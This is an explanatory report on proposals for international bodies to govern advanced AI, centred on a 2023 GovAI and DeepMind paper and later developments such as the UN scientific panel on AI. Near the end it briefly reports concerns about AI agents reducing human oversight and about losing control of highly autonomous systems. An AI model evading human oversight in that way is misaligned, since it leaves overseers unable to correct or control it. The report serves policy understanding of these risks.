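# Proposals for international institutions to govern advanced AI from GovAI and DeepMind researchers

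## Who proposed these institutions, and what leaders were asking for in 2023

International institutions for advanced AI are proposed bodies through which several states, sometimes with companies and civil-society groups, would govern AI systems that no state can govern well alone. "Advanced AI" means highly capable, general-purpose systems, such as the large models behind chatbots, as distinct from a program that only reads X-rays. Some people want a panel of scientists that reports on risks, some want an inspectorate or a rule-making agency, and others want a shared laboratory or a fund that would buy poorer countries access to the technology. Nearly all the proposals draw on the example of an existing organisation in another field.

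In July 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues published *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which listed eight governance functions, meaning tasks an international body might perform, and grouped them into four model institutions. They did not claim that their grouping was the best one, and they left open whether governments should found new bodies or extend existing ones. They also gave reasons why each of the four institutions might fail.

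### The authors and their employers

The paper has eleven authors. Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind, and Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI. Gillian Hadfield was at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute and also did contract work for OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal and the research institute Mila, is one of the best-known scientists in the field. Rumman Chowdhury was at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Robert Trager held posts at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The other three are political scientists: Allison Carnegie of Columbia, Margaret Levi of Stanford and Duncan Snidal of Nuffield College, Oxford.

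The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank that advises governments and companies on the transition to a world with advanced AI. Dafoe founded it at Yale University in 2016. It became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018 and, according to GovAI, left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. Dafoe is now Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance at Google DeepMind, but GovAI's *Team* page still lists him and Barnhart as affiliates and Trager as International Governance Lead.

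Four of the eleven authors worked for companies that the proposed bodies would oversee, and a fifth did contract work for one of them. This is a reason to read carefully the passages that suit those companies. For example, Ho and colleagues warn that a joint research project might draw safety researchers away from the leading companies, and that outside researchers with access to a company's model might copy it. These concerns may still be right, as researchers writing for Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, later raised the same two about a shared AI laboratory. The paper also discusses measures that few companies would welcome, including international inspection of large data centres.

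### Some basic terms

The case for governing AI internationally starts from cross-border externalities, which are the effects, good or bad, that a decision in one country has on people in another who had no part in it. Suppose a company in one country releases a model that can write working malware, and a criminal in a second country uses it against a hospital in a third. The hospital's government had no say over the release, and the company's government, which did, has less reason to prevent the damage because it bears little of it. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even inside the country that regulates, because both the products and the harms cross its borders.

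A dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. AI systems that speed up drug discovery can also come up with dangerous chemicals, and a model that scans code for weaknesses helps attackers as well as the defenders who want to fix them. Such technology is awkward to control because a ban would give up the benefits, while a programme to spread it widely may also spread the dangerous capability.

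International bodies come in two broad kinds. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that intergovernmental organisations admit only sovereign states, while multi-stakeholder ones also admit companies and civil-society groups as formal members. An intergovernmental body may be open to every state, like the United Nations, or limited to a small group of like-minded ones. The choice between the two kinds matters for AI because private companies build the most capable systems. A multi-stakeholder regulator would have the relevant expertise among its members, but those members would include the firms it regulates.

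Such a body may also set standards, monitor compliance and enforce the rules. Standards here are agreed guidelines on how companies should develop and deploy AI and how governments should regulate it. Monitoring means checking whether they are followed, and ranges in intrusiveness from states reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, to on-site inspections. Enforcement means penalising violations. International organisations seldom have the means to do that themselves, so their members have to do it. Ho and colleagues give the example of aviation, where states refuse to let flights into their airspace from countries that lack international certification. They suggest that states might restrict imports of AI in a similar way.

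### The organisations that serve as models

Seven existing organisations come up repeatedly in this debate as models for an AI body. Ho and colleagues draw on all of them.

| Organisation | What it does | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Convenes scientists to assess the published research on climate change for governments | Assessing evidence |
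| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets standards for civil aviation and checks whether states apply them | Setting and monitoring standards |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Does the equivalent for shipping | Setting and monitoring standards |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and reviews how countries apply them | Setting and monitoring standards |
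| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Promotes nuclear safety and checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear programmes to military use | Inspection |
| Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | Funds vaccine innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for low-income countries | Buying and distributing |
| CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research | Runs a particle-physics laboratory that its member states pay for together | Research |

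Public discussion in 2023 centered on two existing institutions, the IAEA and CERN. Both date from the 1950s, but they do different work. The IAEA's inspectors check what others are doing. CERN's main function, according to Chatham House, has been to provide equipment for fundamental physics that would be too expensive for any one country. It has historically not set technical standards, and it has no authority over what physicists do elsewhere.

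### The calls of spring and summer 2023

Several people asked for some kind of international body before the best-known calls came. In March 2023 the astronomer Martin Rees and two co-writers urged the G20 group of large economies to set up an international panel on technological change. In April Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, who both work on AI, argued in *The Economist* for an international agency for AI. Chowdhury argued for global oversight in *Wired*. Ho and colleagues cite all three pieces among the proposals their paper responds to, and Chowdhury is one of the paper's eleven authors.

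The most famous version of the idea came from OpenAI's founders. On 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI projects. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even an AI that matches people across the board. They also suggested a quite different arrangement, in which major governments would set up a joint project that included many existing development efforts. The circle of people working on these questions was small, and those thanked in the post include Brundage, who would soon co-author the 2023 paper, and Jade Leung, who had helped found and lead GovAI.

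Three weeks later, on 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, according to a Xinhua report that China Daily ran as *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) presented this as support for a proposal by AI executives, which is a fair account of the idea's origin.

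By July Guterres had widened the list of possible models. On 18 July, a week after Google DeepMind announced the 2023 paper, the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as models for it. He also gave reasons why AI would be harder to govern than earlier technologies. Powerful AI models were already available to the general public, and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. Unlike nuclear material and chemical agents, AI tools could also move around the world "leaving very little trace". This last point matters for the IAEA comparison because nuclear inspectors have a physical substance to count.

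The British position is harder to establish because the details come from the press. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak visited President Biden in Washington in early June. Fox News, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that one of his proposals was a "CERN for AI". Eastern Mirror, an Indian newspaper, citing *The Times*, reported that Downing Street was considering a global AI authority in London modeled on the IAEA. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* combined the two ideas in a three-part plan: a summit in London that autumn, a watchdog similar to the IAEA, and an international research body under the auspices of CERN itself.

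Sunak's public words were vaguer. On 12 June, he announced the summit in *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) and said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He mentioned neither CERN nor the IAEA. His only comparison was with COP, the UN climate conferences at which governments negotiate. The call for a CERN-like body that people usually attribute to him therefore rests on what officials and allies told newspapers.

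### One debate, several different jobs

All these speakers wanted some kind of international body for AI, but they disagreed about what it should do. The disagreement was easy to miss because they often just named a famous organisation.

A group of willing countries can start a CERN-style laboratory on their own if they have money, computers and good researchers, but an IAEA-style inspectorate needs the consent of the states whose companies it would inspect, including reluctant ones. If the countries with the most capable developers stay out, the laboratory may still produce useful research, but the inspectorate loses most of its purpose. A scientific panel like the IPCC needs less than either because it only reviews existing research, but it cannot compel anyone to act on its findings.

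Some participants treated regulation and research as separate jobs. Sajid Javid, a former British Chancellor, thought both models suited Sunak's plans. Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator* quotes him as saying "you need a regulator and also ethical research". Others combined the two jobs. In June 2023 Tony Blair and William Hague, former leaders of the two main British parties, recommended a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel and loosely modelled on CERN, to research and test AI with companies and other countries. Within five years, according to The Independent's *UK should set up ‘national lab’ to become world leader in AI*, it was to "form the international regulatory function" for AI. CERN has never been a regulator, so it is a model for at most the research and testing. Guterres proposed an entity with even more duties. It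 would gather expertise for governments, support joint research and development, and administer agreed monitoring mechanisms.

The same name could also mean different things. According to CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* page, this network of European AI researchers had used the slogan since 2018 to call for large public investment in computing infrastructure and research, with the aim of European excellence in AI. That is quite different from a safety project with the United States as a partner. Ho and colleagues use the IAEA as a precedent for two of their four institutions. Its inspections are a model for the body that might monitor compliance with AI rules, and its nuclear fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails, is a model for the body that would widen access to AI. Someone who asks for "an IAEA for AI" could therefore mean a body that restricts the technology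 or one that distributes it.

Ho (2023) announced the paper on 11 July in a post titled *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*. He wrote that analogies with aviation, particle physics and nuclear technology can be a useful start, but that the technologies that come out of AI will be unlike all three. He proposed asking first which specific benefits and risks of AI need to be managed internationally, then which governance functions they require, and only then which organisations could best provide those functions. Most of the calls that spring had started with an organisation and worked back to the tasks it might perform.

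## How the 2023 paper gets from risks to four institutions

The 2023 paper moves from benefits and risks to functions and then to institutions, the order Ho recommended when he announced it. A reader can accept the early steps and still reject the later ones. The case for some kind of international action is considerably stronger than the case for these four institutions.

### Why national governments may not be enough

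The paper gives four reasons for governing AI internationally. Many societies lack access to the technology, and mismatched national rules slow its spread. Misuse and accidents harm other countries, and rivalry discourages states from regulating.

On access, Ho and colleagues argue that developers may neglect the needs of poorer countries. These countries also tend to lack the internet service, computing power and trained people needed to benefit from AI. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Digital Watch's *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows*, drawing on the same research, puts the figure at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and the gap is growing. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70.1%, while the United States, home to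 several of the leading developers, ranked 21st at 31.3%. A country evidently does not need to build frontier AI to use it widely, though it may need wealth like the Emirates'. This suggests that a body trying to widen access should worry about infrastructure and skills at least as much as about who builds the models.

Mismatched rules can also stop AI from reaching a country. A developer may refuse to sell there because complying with one more set of rules costs too much, or because it fears that customers will misuse the system or steal its design. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, lists weaker governance as another drawback of incompatible rules. In *AI Regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) explain that a company that finds a country's rules too burdensome may turn to regulatory arbitrage, arranging its business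 so that laxer rules apply. The government must then either tolerate some evasion or try to extend its rules beyond its borders. Rules differ widely in practice. The European Union has a binding AI Act, parts of which it postponed in 2026, while the Trump administration prefers voluntary measures, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes.

Misuse and accidents, the harmful cross-border externalities, are the most direct reason for international action. One of the paper's examples of potential misuse is a chemistry experiment that Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) also recount in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. Researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for toxic molecules instead of medicines. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many molecules that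 the software predicted would be far more toxic. Ho and colleagues worry about accidents because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system will behave as intended in unfamiliar circumstances, and as systems improve, people will want to use them where a failure would do more harm.

The number of actors who can cause such harm may also grow. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. Rules for only a few large companies would then not be enough, and the authors suggest that governments might have to consider controlling the ingredients of AI.

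Rivalry was the most speculative of the four reasons in 2023. Ho and colleagues wrote that the geopolitical benefits of AI "may disincline states to adequately regulate" it, and that people were already citing national competitiveness to argue against regulation. There is now much better evidence for this. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down together. He said that voluntary action by one company would not be enough, and asked for common standards among democracies and negotiations with countries such as China. President Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). But rivalry had evidently not ended all control. In June the same administration had used export-control law to block two Anthropic models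 for a couple of weeks, because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks governments that reason as Trump does are making a mistake. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that a technological lead gained by dropping safeguards does not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. If he is right, a state could regulate by itself and lose little, and it would have less need of an international agreement. But the 2023 paper's argument still holds as long as governments believe that regulating would make them lose the race, because each will then want some assurance about the others before it regulates.

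Not every AI problem necessarily needs an international body, and Ho and colleagues do not offer a test for telling which ones do. Trager and sixteen other researchers later proposed one in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024). Because international cooperation is complex and costly, they ask four questions about a policy area: whether its effects cross borders, whether companies can escape strict rules by moving, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to work together. They found strong benefits from cooperation in five of the nine areas they examined, including the evaluation of models, the monitoring of incidents and the oversight of companies that provide computing power. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, bias mitigation and the distribution of chips.

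### Four objectives and eight functions

Ho and colleagues turn the four reasons into four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risk factors. Geopolitical risk factors are pressures between states, such as a race to build AI first, that make the other risks worse.

They then list eight functions that an international body might perform to meet these objectives. Four of them concern research and the spread of technology:

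- Safety research: study how to make AI systems reliable and harder to misuse, or support others who do.
- Consensus: help countries reach a common understanding of AI's opportunities and risks, and of what to do about the risks.
- Development: build frontier AI, meaning systems at the leading edge.
- Distribution: give people access to such systems, and help with the education, infrastructure and local businesses needed to use them.

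The other four concern making and enforcing rules:

- Standards: set guidelines for companies and for the governments that regulate them.
- Implementation: help countries put the standards into practice.
- Monitoring: carry out audits and evaluations, and issue certificates or licences, to make sure that parties keep to standards and agreements.
- Inputs: manage or keep track of the ingredients of potentially dangerous AI, such as chips, data and the models themselves.

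The 2023 paper lists existing international efforts for only three of the eight functions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 and the ITU were trying to build consensus, and the standards bodies ISO and IEC had begun work on standards. For control of inputs, the paper cites the restrictions that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had placed on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. These are an odd example of international governance, because three allied governments imposed them on a rival that had not agreed to them, whereas an international body would presumably control inputs under rules that its members accept. By that standard, nobody was controlling inputs internationally in 2023.

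### Reading the table

The paper's central table lists the objectives in rows and the functions in columns. Each cell shows whether the function would serve the objective, and the bottom row names the institution to which Ho and colleagues assign each function.

| Objective | Safety research | Consensus | Development | Distribution | Standards | Implementation | Monitoring | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
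| Spreading beneficial technology | No | Yes | Maybe | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Harmonising regulation | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ensuring safe development and use | Maybe | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Managing geopolitical risk factors | No | No | Maybe | Maybe | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Institution** | AI Safety Project | Commission on Frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | Frontier AI Collaborative | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

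Each row of the table shows which functions an objective requires. Harmonising regulation, for example, requires only a body that sets standards and helps countries apply them. The columns show which objectives each function supports, such as consensus, which helps both to spread the technology and to make it safe. Of the 32 cells, nine contain "Yes", eight "Maybe" and fifteen "No". Five of the eight "Maybe" cells are in the row on safe development and use, so the researchers were least sure what was needed for the objective that had prompted most of the public calls that spring.

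Two governments may both want AI to be safe, but each may fear that the other will regulate less and pull ahead. In the row on geopolitical risk, standards and implementation get a "No", probably because they help a government that already wants to regulate but give it no information about its rival. Monitoring gets a "Yes". If each government can check that the other is keeping an agreement, neither has to assume that the other is breaking it. Control of inputs also gets a "Yes", because limiting who can obtain the inputs needed to build dangerous AI may stop it from spreading, and tracking those inputs makes monitoring easier. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, which is hard to hide.

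Development and distribution get only a "Maybe" because the argument for them has more steps. An international body with its own advanced AI could offer access to countries that agree to regulate more strictly or limit military uses. It might also make a race less dangerous, since a state that fell behind could still turn to a neutral coalition with powerful technology. Ho and colleagues call these ideas speculative. For either to work, the body's AI would have to be good enough that governments would change their policies to get it.

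A "Yes" in this row means that the function would help if states agreed to it, not that they will agree. The paper concedes in a footnote that adequate monitoring "across major geopolitical divides" would be highly difficult, but adds that major powers might share an interest in safety. A year later, Trager was less sure which approach to rivalry was the most promising. He, Emery‑Xu and another co-author compared several ways of governing the military side of powerful AI. One was a non-proliferation regime, which would keep the technology from spreading, as control of inputs is meant to do. Another was verified limits on development, which depend on monitoring. A third was an international monopoly, in which a single organisation would control the most advanced systems. This is a far more ambitious version of the joint development that gets a "Maybe" in the 2023 table.

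Emery‑Xu and colleagues found a strong precedent only for non-proliferation. They knew of no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which counts against verified limits. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than verified limits, but states might have to give up some sovereignty. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which of the three was most feasible. Their article deals with states' military programmes, which are harder to govern than companies, so it does not contradict the 2023 table. But it does show that the difference between "Yes" and "Maybe" in the table's geopolitical row deserves little weight.

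### Where the table and the institutions part company

Monitoring gets a "Yes" for geopolitical risk but only a "Maybe" for safe development and use. By the 2023 paper's reasoning, the danger of AI does not by itself establish the need for an international inspectorate, though many people who wanted one in 2023 argued from that danger. If governments all want safe AI and only lack knowledge or staff, standards and technical help may be enough. Ho and colleagues point out that many countries adopt the Financial Action Task Force's standards without being full members, because they see doing so as in their own interest. Monitoring becomes necessary "where states have incentives to undercut each other's regulatory commitments". Advocates of inspections therefore have to show that states would be tempted to cheat, but the stronger that temptation, the harder it will be to get states to agree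 to inspections.

Safety research has the weakest support of the eight functions. In the table, it gets a single "Maybe", for safe development and use, and "No" everywhere else. The text is just as tentative, stating that international research may be beneficial if it speeds up progress on safety or spreads the results more widely. Yet the function has its own institution, the AI Safety Project, while the Advanced AI Governance Organization covers four functions, each with at least one "Yes". The authors argue for the project on the grounds that safety research is a public good, meaning that everyone can benefit from it whether or not they paid, so companies and governments may spend too little on it. But this is a reason to fund the research, which governments could do through grants or one of the other three institutions, and the table does not show that it needs a separate body.

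Similarly, development of frontier AI gets three "Maybe" cells and no "Yes". Ho and colleagues pair it in the Frontier AI Collaborative with distribution, which has firmer support. The Collaborative could do much of its work by buying access from existing companies or paying them to develop what poorer countries need, without building anything itself.

The Governance Organization raises the opposite problem, because it combines functions that serve different purposes. The columns for standards and implementation are identical, with both functions serving harmonisation and safety. The columns for monitoring and inputs are also identical, but those functions chiefly serve to manage rivalry. If the functions alone decided the matter, one would expect two organisations, a standards agency that helps countries regulate and an inspectorate that checks on them. The 2023 paper has only one, so what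 many people call "an IAEA for AI" is not a separate model. Setting standards and monitoring compliance are both objectives of the Governance Organization, and the paper says the weight each should get depends on the challenges the organisation has to address.

There is a case for having one organisation both set standards and inspect for compliance. Inspectors need a standard to check against, and the international bodies for aviation and shipping already do both jobs. But Ho and colleagues note that agreement gets harder to reach as monitoring gets more intrusive. A government that would welcome help with its AI rules might stay out of an organisation that could later ask to inspect its data centres.

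The paper's table places control of inputs under the Governance Organization, but the text describes that organisation's work only as standards, implementation and monitoring. The description mentions computing power as a way to make large AI projects easier to track, and as a reward that members might offer to countries that join. The paper never explains how an international body would manage chips, data or models. This omission matters because control of inputs is one of only two functions with a "Yes" for geopolitical risk. Dennis and colleagues later found that cooperation has strong benefits for overseeing computing providers but lower or mixed ones for distributing chips, which suggests that "inputs" may also be too broad a category for one answer.

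The table also leaves out how the functions depend on each other. Consensus gets a "No" for both harmonising regulation and managing geopolitical risk. But the authors say elsewhere that countries will be hard to persuade to adopt standards if they do not agree about the risks, and that broad agreement might persuade states to accept monitoring. A scientific commission could therefore matter a great deal for objectives marked "No" in its column. It is safer to read the cells as showing only what each function does directly.

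### How the functions became four institutions

Ho and colleagues say they grouped the functions into models that "exhibit internal synergies and have precedents in existing organizations". Their argument was meant to avoid starting from famous organisations, but its last step uses precedents. This probably explains why safety research has its own institution, since calls for a CERN-like body had already supplied a precedent. That August, Ho wrote a summary of the paper, which mentions that the chair of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government body for AI safety, had suggested a project modelled on CERN.

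The paper therefore proposes two collaborative bodies, which are easy to confuse. The AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to study how to make AI safe, using models that companies had agreed to share. The Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or build AI and give more countries access to it. If "a CERN for AI" means a shared laboratory that builds the most advanced systems, the paper assigns that function to the Collaborative, and the function gets no "Yes" in the table. The paper mentions CERN only as a precedent for the Safety Project.

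The paper allows for some of the models to be combined, and it calls the commission and the Safety Project an obvious pairing. A commission that reviews the evidence could begin to do its own research, or a research project could start to summarise the state of knowledge and gradually become the body that governments turn to for a scientific view. The Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway, and with more money it could become a leading Safety Project. In both mergers the Safety Project could be absorbed into another body, which fits its weak position in the table. The paper suggests no merger for the Governance Organization but links it loosely to the Collaborative, since access to the Collaborative's technology could be a reward for countries that accept the Governance Organization's rules. A later literature review, *International AI Institutions*, calls for more research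 on whether one institution can perform several of these functions well.

A theory from political science supports the general approach. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) recount a 2001 argument by Koremenos and others that the design of an international institution, including who may join and how it makes decisions, responds to the kind of cooperation problem it is meant to solve. If so, it makes sense to work out the problem before choosing the institution. However, Guey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Geith and others of more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI, which found that they hardly divide the work among themselves by function. Guey and colleagues also describe how states that dislike the rules of existing institutions create rival ones, and they interpret China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation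 Organization this way. A list of functions can show what work is needed, but governments also care about who will control the institution that does it.

The same method can lead to a different answer even without such politics. The Carnegie Endowment also started from functional objectives but concluded that they would require several overlapping institutions with different members, most of them existing bodies with wider mandates.

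In the 2023 paper, Ho and colleagues call the four institutions "idealized models" and do not insist on their own grouping or on founding new bodies. Governments, companies, universities and civil-society groups might all take part. They say their list of functions is not exhaustive, and they leave open whether the conditions under which such institutions would do the most good will ever arise. In the August summary, they wrote that further work was needed to determine which of the models suited present needs, given what governments were already doing, how to design them in practice, and whether their weaknesses could be overcome.

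## The case for a scientific commission

The Commission on Frontier AI is the most modest of the four institutions proposed in the 2023 paper. It would bring experts together to assess the evidence on advanced AI, including its dual-use capabilities and the effect of regulation on innovation, but it would have no authority over companies or states. In 2025 the United Nations created a similar body, a scientific panel on AI co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper.

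### Why governments might want a commission

Ho and colleagues begin with the disagreement among experts, which they warn might get worse as AI systems become more numerous and have larger effects. In 2023, prominent researchers disagreed even about whether advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. While experts disagree, almost any government can find a respectable scientist who supports what it already wants to do. A commission could at least separate the settled questions from the open ones, which would leave governments with less to argue about.

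Some risks may also call for action before they appear. Governments need time to write rules and train the people who apply them, so a government that waits for proof of harm will act late. Ho and colleagues add that preparation is hard because there is no widely accepted account of where AI development is heading. Three years later the UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), described much the same problem in its preliminary report as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to decide well but may get it too late. This is a good reason to want early advice, but a commission that reviews published research cannot report evidence that nobody has gathered yet. It can still give governments more than most have now by telling them what experts expect and how sure they are.

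Shared findings should also make joint action easier. If an American agency declared a Chinese model unsafe, officials in Beijing would probably suspect a commercial motive, and officials in Washington would probably suspect the same of a Chinese finding. A report by scientists from both countries and many others would be harder to dismiss. Most governments also could not do the work alone. The UN panel says that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. No single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, according to the panel's page on its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

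Agreeing that advanced AI is dangerous does not remove the temptation to race to build it, but a scientific commission requires so little of governments that it can do useful work during a race.

### How the IPCC and IPBES work

The best-known precedent is the IPCC, the climate panel. Governments nominate the experts who review the published research. According to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments also help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while the experts assess the evidence and write the report.

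In an unusual approval step, government representatives and scientists go through the summary line by line until everyone accepts it. Governments can ask for changes, such as softer wording, but each change must be consistent with the longer scientific report that the summary condenses. A government that has approved every line will find it hard to disown the result. The procedure is slow, and Oweke writes that approval has become more difficult as climate change has become more political.

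The IPCC aims to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". For example, it can report how much warming a given quantity of emissions would cause, but it does not tell a country to adopt a carbon tax. Ho and colleagues suggest that an AI commission might adopt the same rule. It could report how often safety tests miss a dangerous capability and leave governments to decide whether to restrict a model.

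A second precedent, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), does similar work in its field. The paper borrows one idea from it, the foundational "Conceptual Framework" that IPBES wrote to give researchers a common language for combining separate strands of work. AI could use one too, because a computer scientist who tests models, an economist who studies jobs and a lawyer who studies liability may all write about the "risk" of AI and mean different things.

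### Thin science and politics

One of the two main difficulties Ho and colleagues foresaw for a commission was that there was little research on the risks of advanced AI for it to assess. By comparison, they note, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment. Those figures cover only the assessment's volume on physical science. AI systems also change while researchers are studying them. They therefore suggest that a commission should review research and also encourage it by holding conferences and workshops and publishing research agendas. It would also need highly competent experts who work at the cutting edge of the technology.

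The other difficulty was politicisation, so the paper calls for a clear buffer between the experts and policymakers who act on their states' interests. The IPCC has some protection because a government that wants to distort its findings has to contend with the large, established discipline of climate science. AI risk has no such discipline, so copying the IPCC's rules would give an AI commission less protection.

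The choice of members makes both problems harder. Ho and colleagues would ideally have broad geographic representation in the main decision-making bodies and mostly scientific experts in the working groups. But people who understand frontier systems well are concentrated in a few countries and companies. A commission chosen to represent the world may have too few of them, and other countries may regard one chosen for expertise alone as a club of those who build AI.

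The paper concludes that the commission's objective is worthwhile in most circumstances, but that a commission seeking broad political representation might be unable to build scientific consensus. It adds that the speed of change may require "more nimble" scientific advisory panels with less formal structure and less political authority.

### The less formal report came first

Governments tried the less formal approach within months. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the participating governments agreed to support a report on the science of advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. Its writers published an interim version in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Participating countries nominated advisers, but the writers controlled the text.

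Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises a session on 20 February 2026 at which Bengio discussed the new edition with ministers and officials. Asked what had changed since 2025, he pointed to the rapid rise of AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They can work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with each other, all of which reduces human oversight.

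The report supports the paper's suggestion that less formal panels might move faster. Its first version appeared six months after the summit, before the UN had agreed to have a panel. The UN panel's preliminary report also relies on it, citing the 2026 edition for the evidence dilemma and for the finding that current governance instruments are fragmented and insufficient. It looks as though the smaller body did part of the scientific work and the UN panel then took the results to a wider group of governments. But Bengio leads both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

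### How the UN panel came about

In September 2024, UN member states agreed to create a panel, as a temporary UN advisory body had recommended. While they negotiated the details, Robert Trager, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, helped write a design for it, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). The design aims to balance rigour and legitimacy, which the 2023 paper had described as being in tension.

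The General Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025, but governments wanted different things from the panel. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the European Union's speaker stressed scientific independence, while the speaker for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, stressed capacity-building and a real part in AI governance.

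The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members serving three-year terms in a personal capacity. They are to publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with thematic briefs when they see a need. They may consider only non-military AI, which is a serious restriction because the technology is dual-use and governments worry a good deal about how their rivals' armed forces will use it.

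According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, an open call for members in September and October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He then recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. States could also nominate people, and the resolution required "due consideration" of their nominations. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer.

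In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of panel members. The list was approved by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and a related forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but had reservations about the expert Russia had nominated, alleging close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. America's allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The politicisation that Ho and colleagues feared had therefore begun before the panel first met,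 though the dispute was over its existence and one of its members rather than its findings.

The rule on nationality shows how the UN handled the tension between representation and expertise. The United States and China have only four of the 40 members, although, by the panel's own account, companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The panel gets some of its knowledge of the frontier from members who work for such companies. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names a French research director at Google DeepMind and an Ethiopian scientist at Microsoft. The paper had asked for experts from the cutting edge, and many of them work for the companies that a commission has to assess. Including them gives the panel knowledge of the newest systems, but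 it also needs to show that their employers do not influence its work.

### What the panel has published

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its central warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that current safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. It finds that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also reports that AI development is concentrated, with the United States holding 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%.

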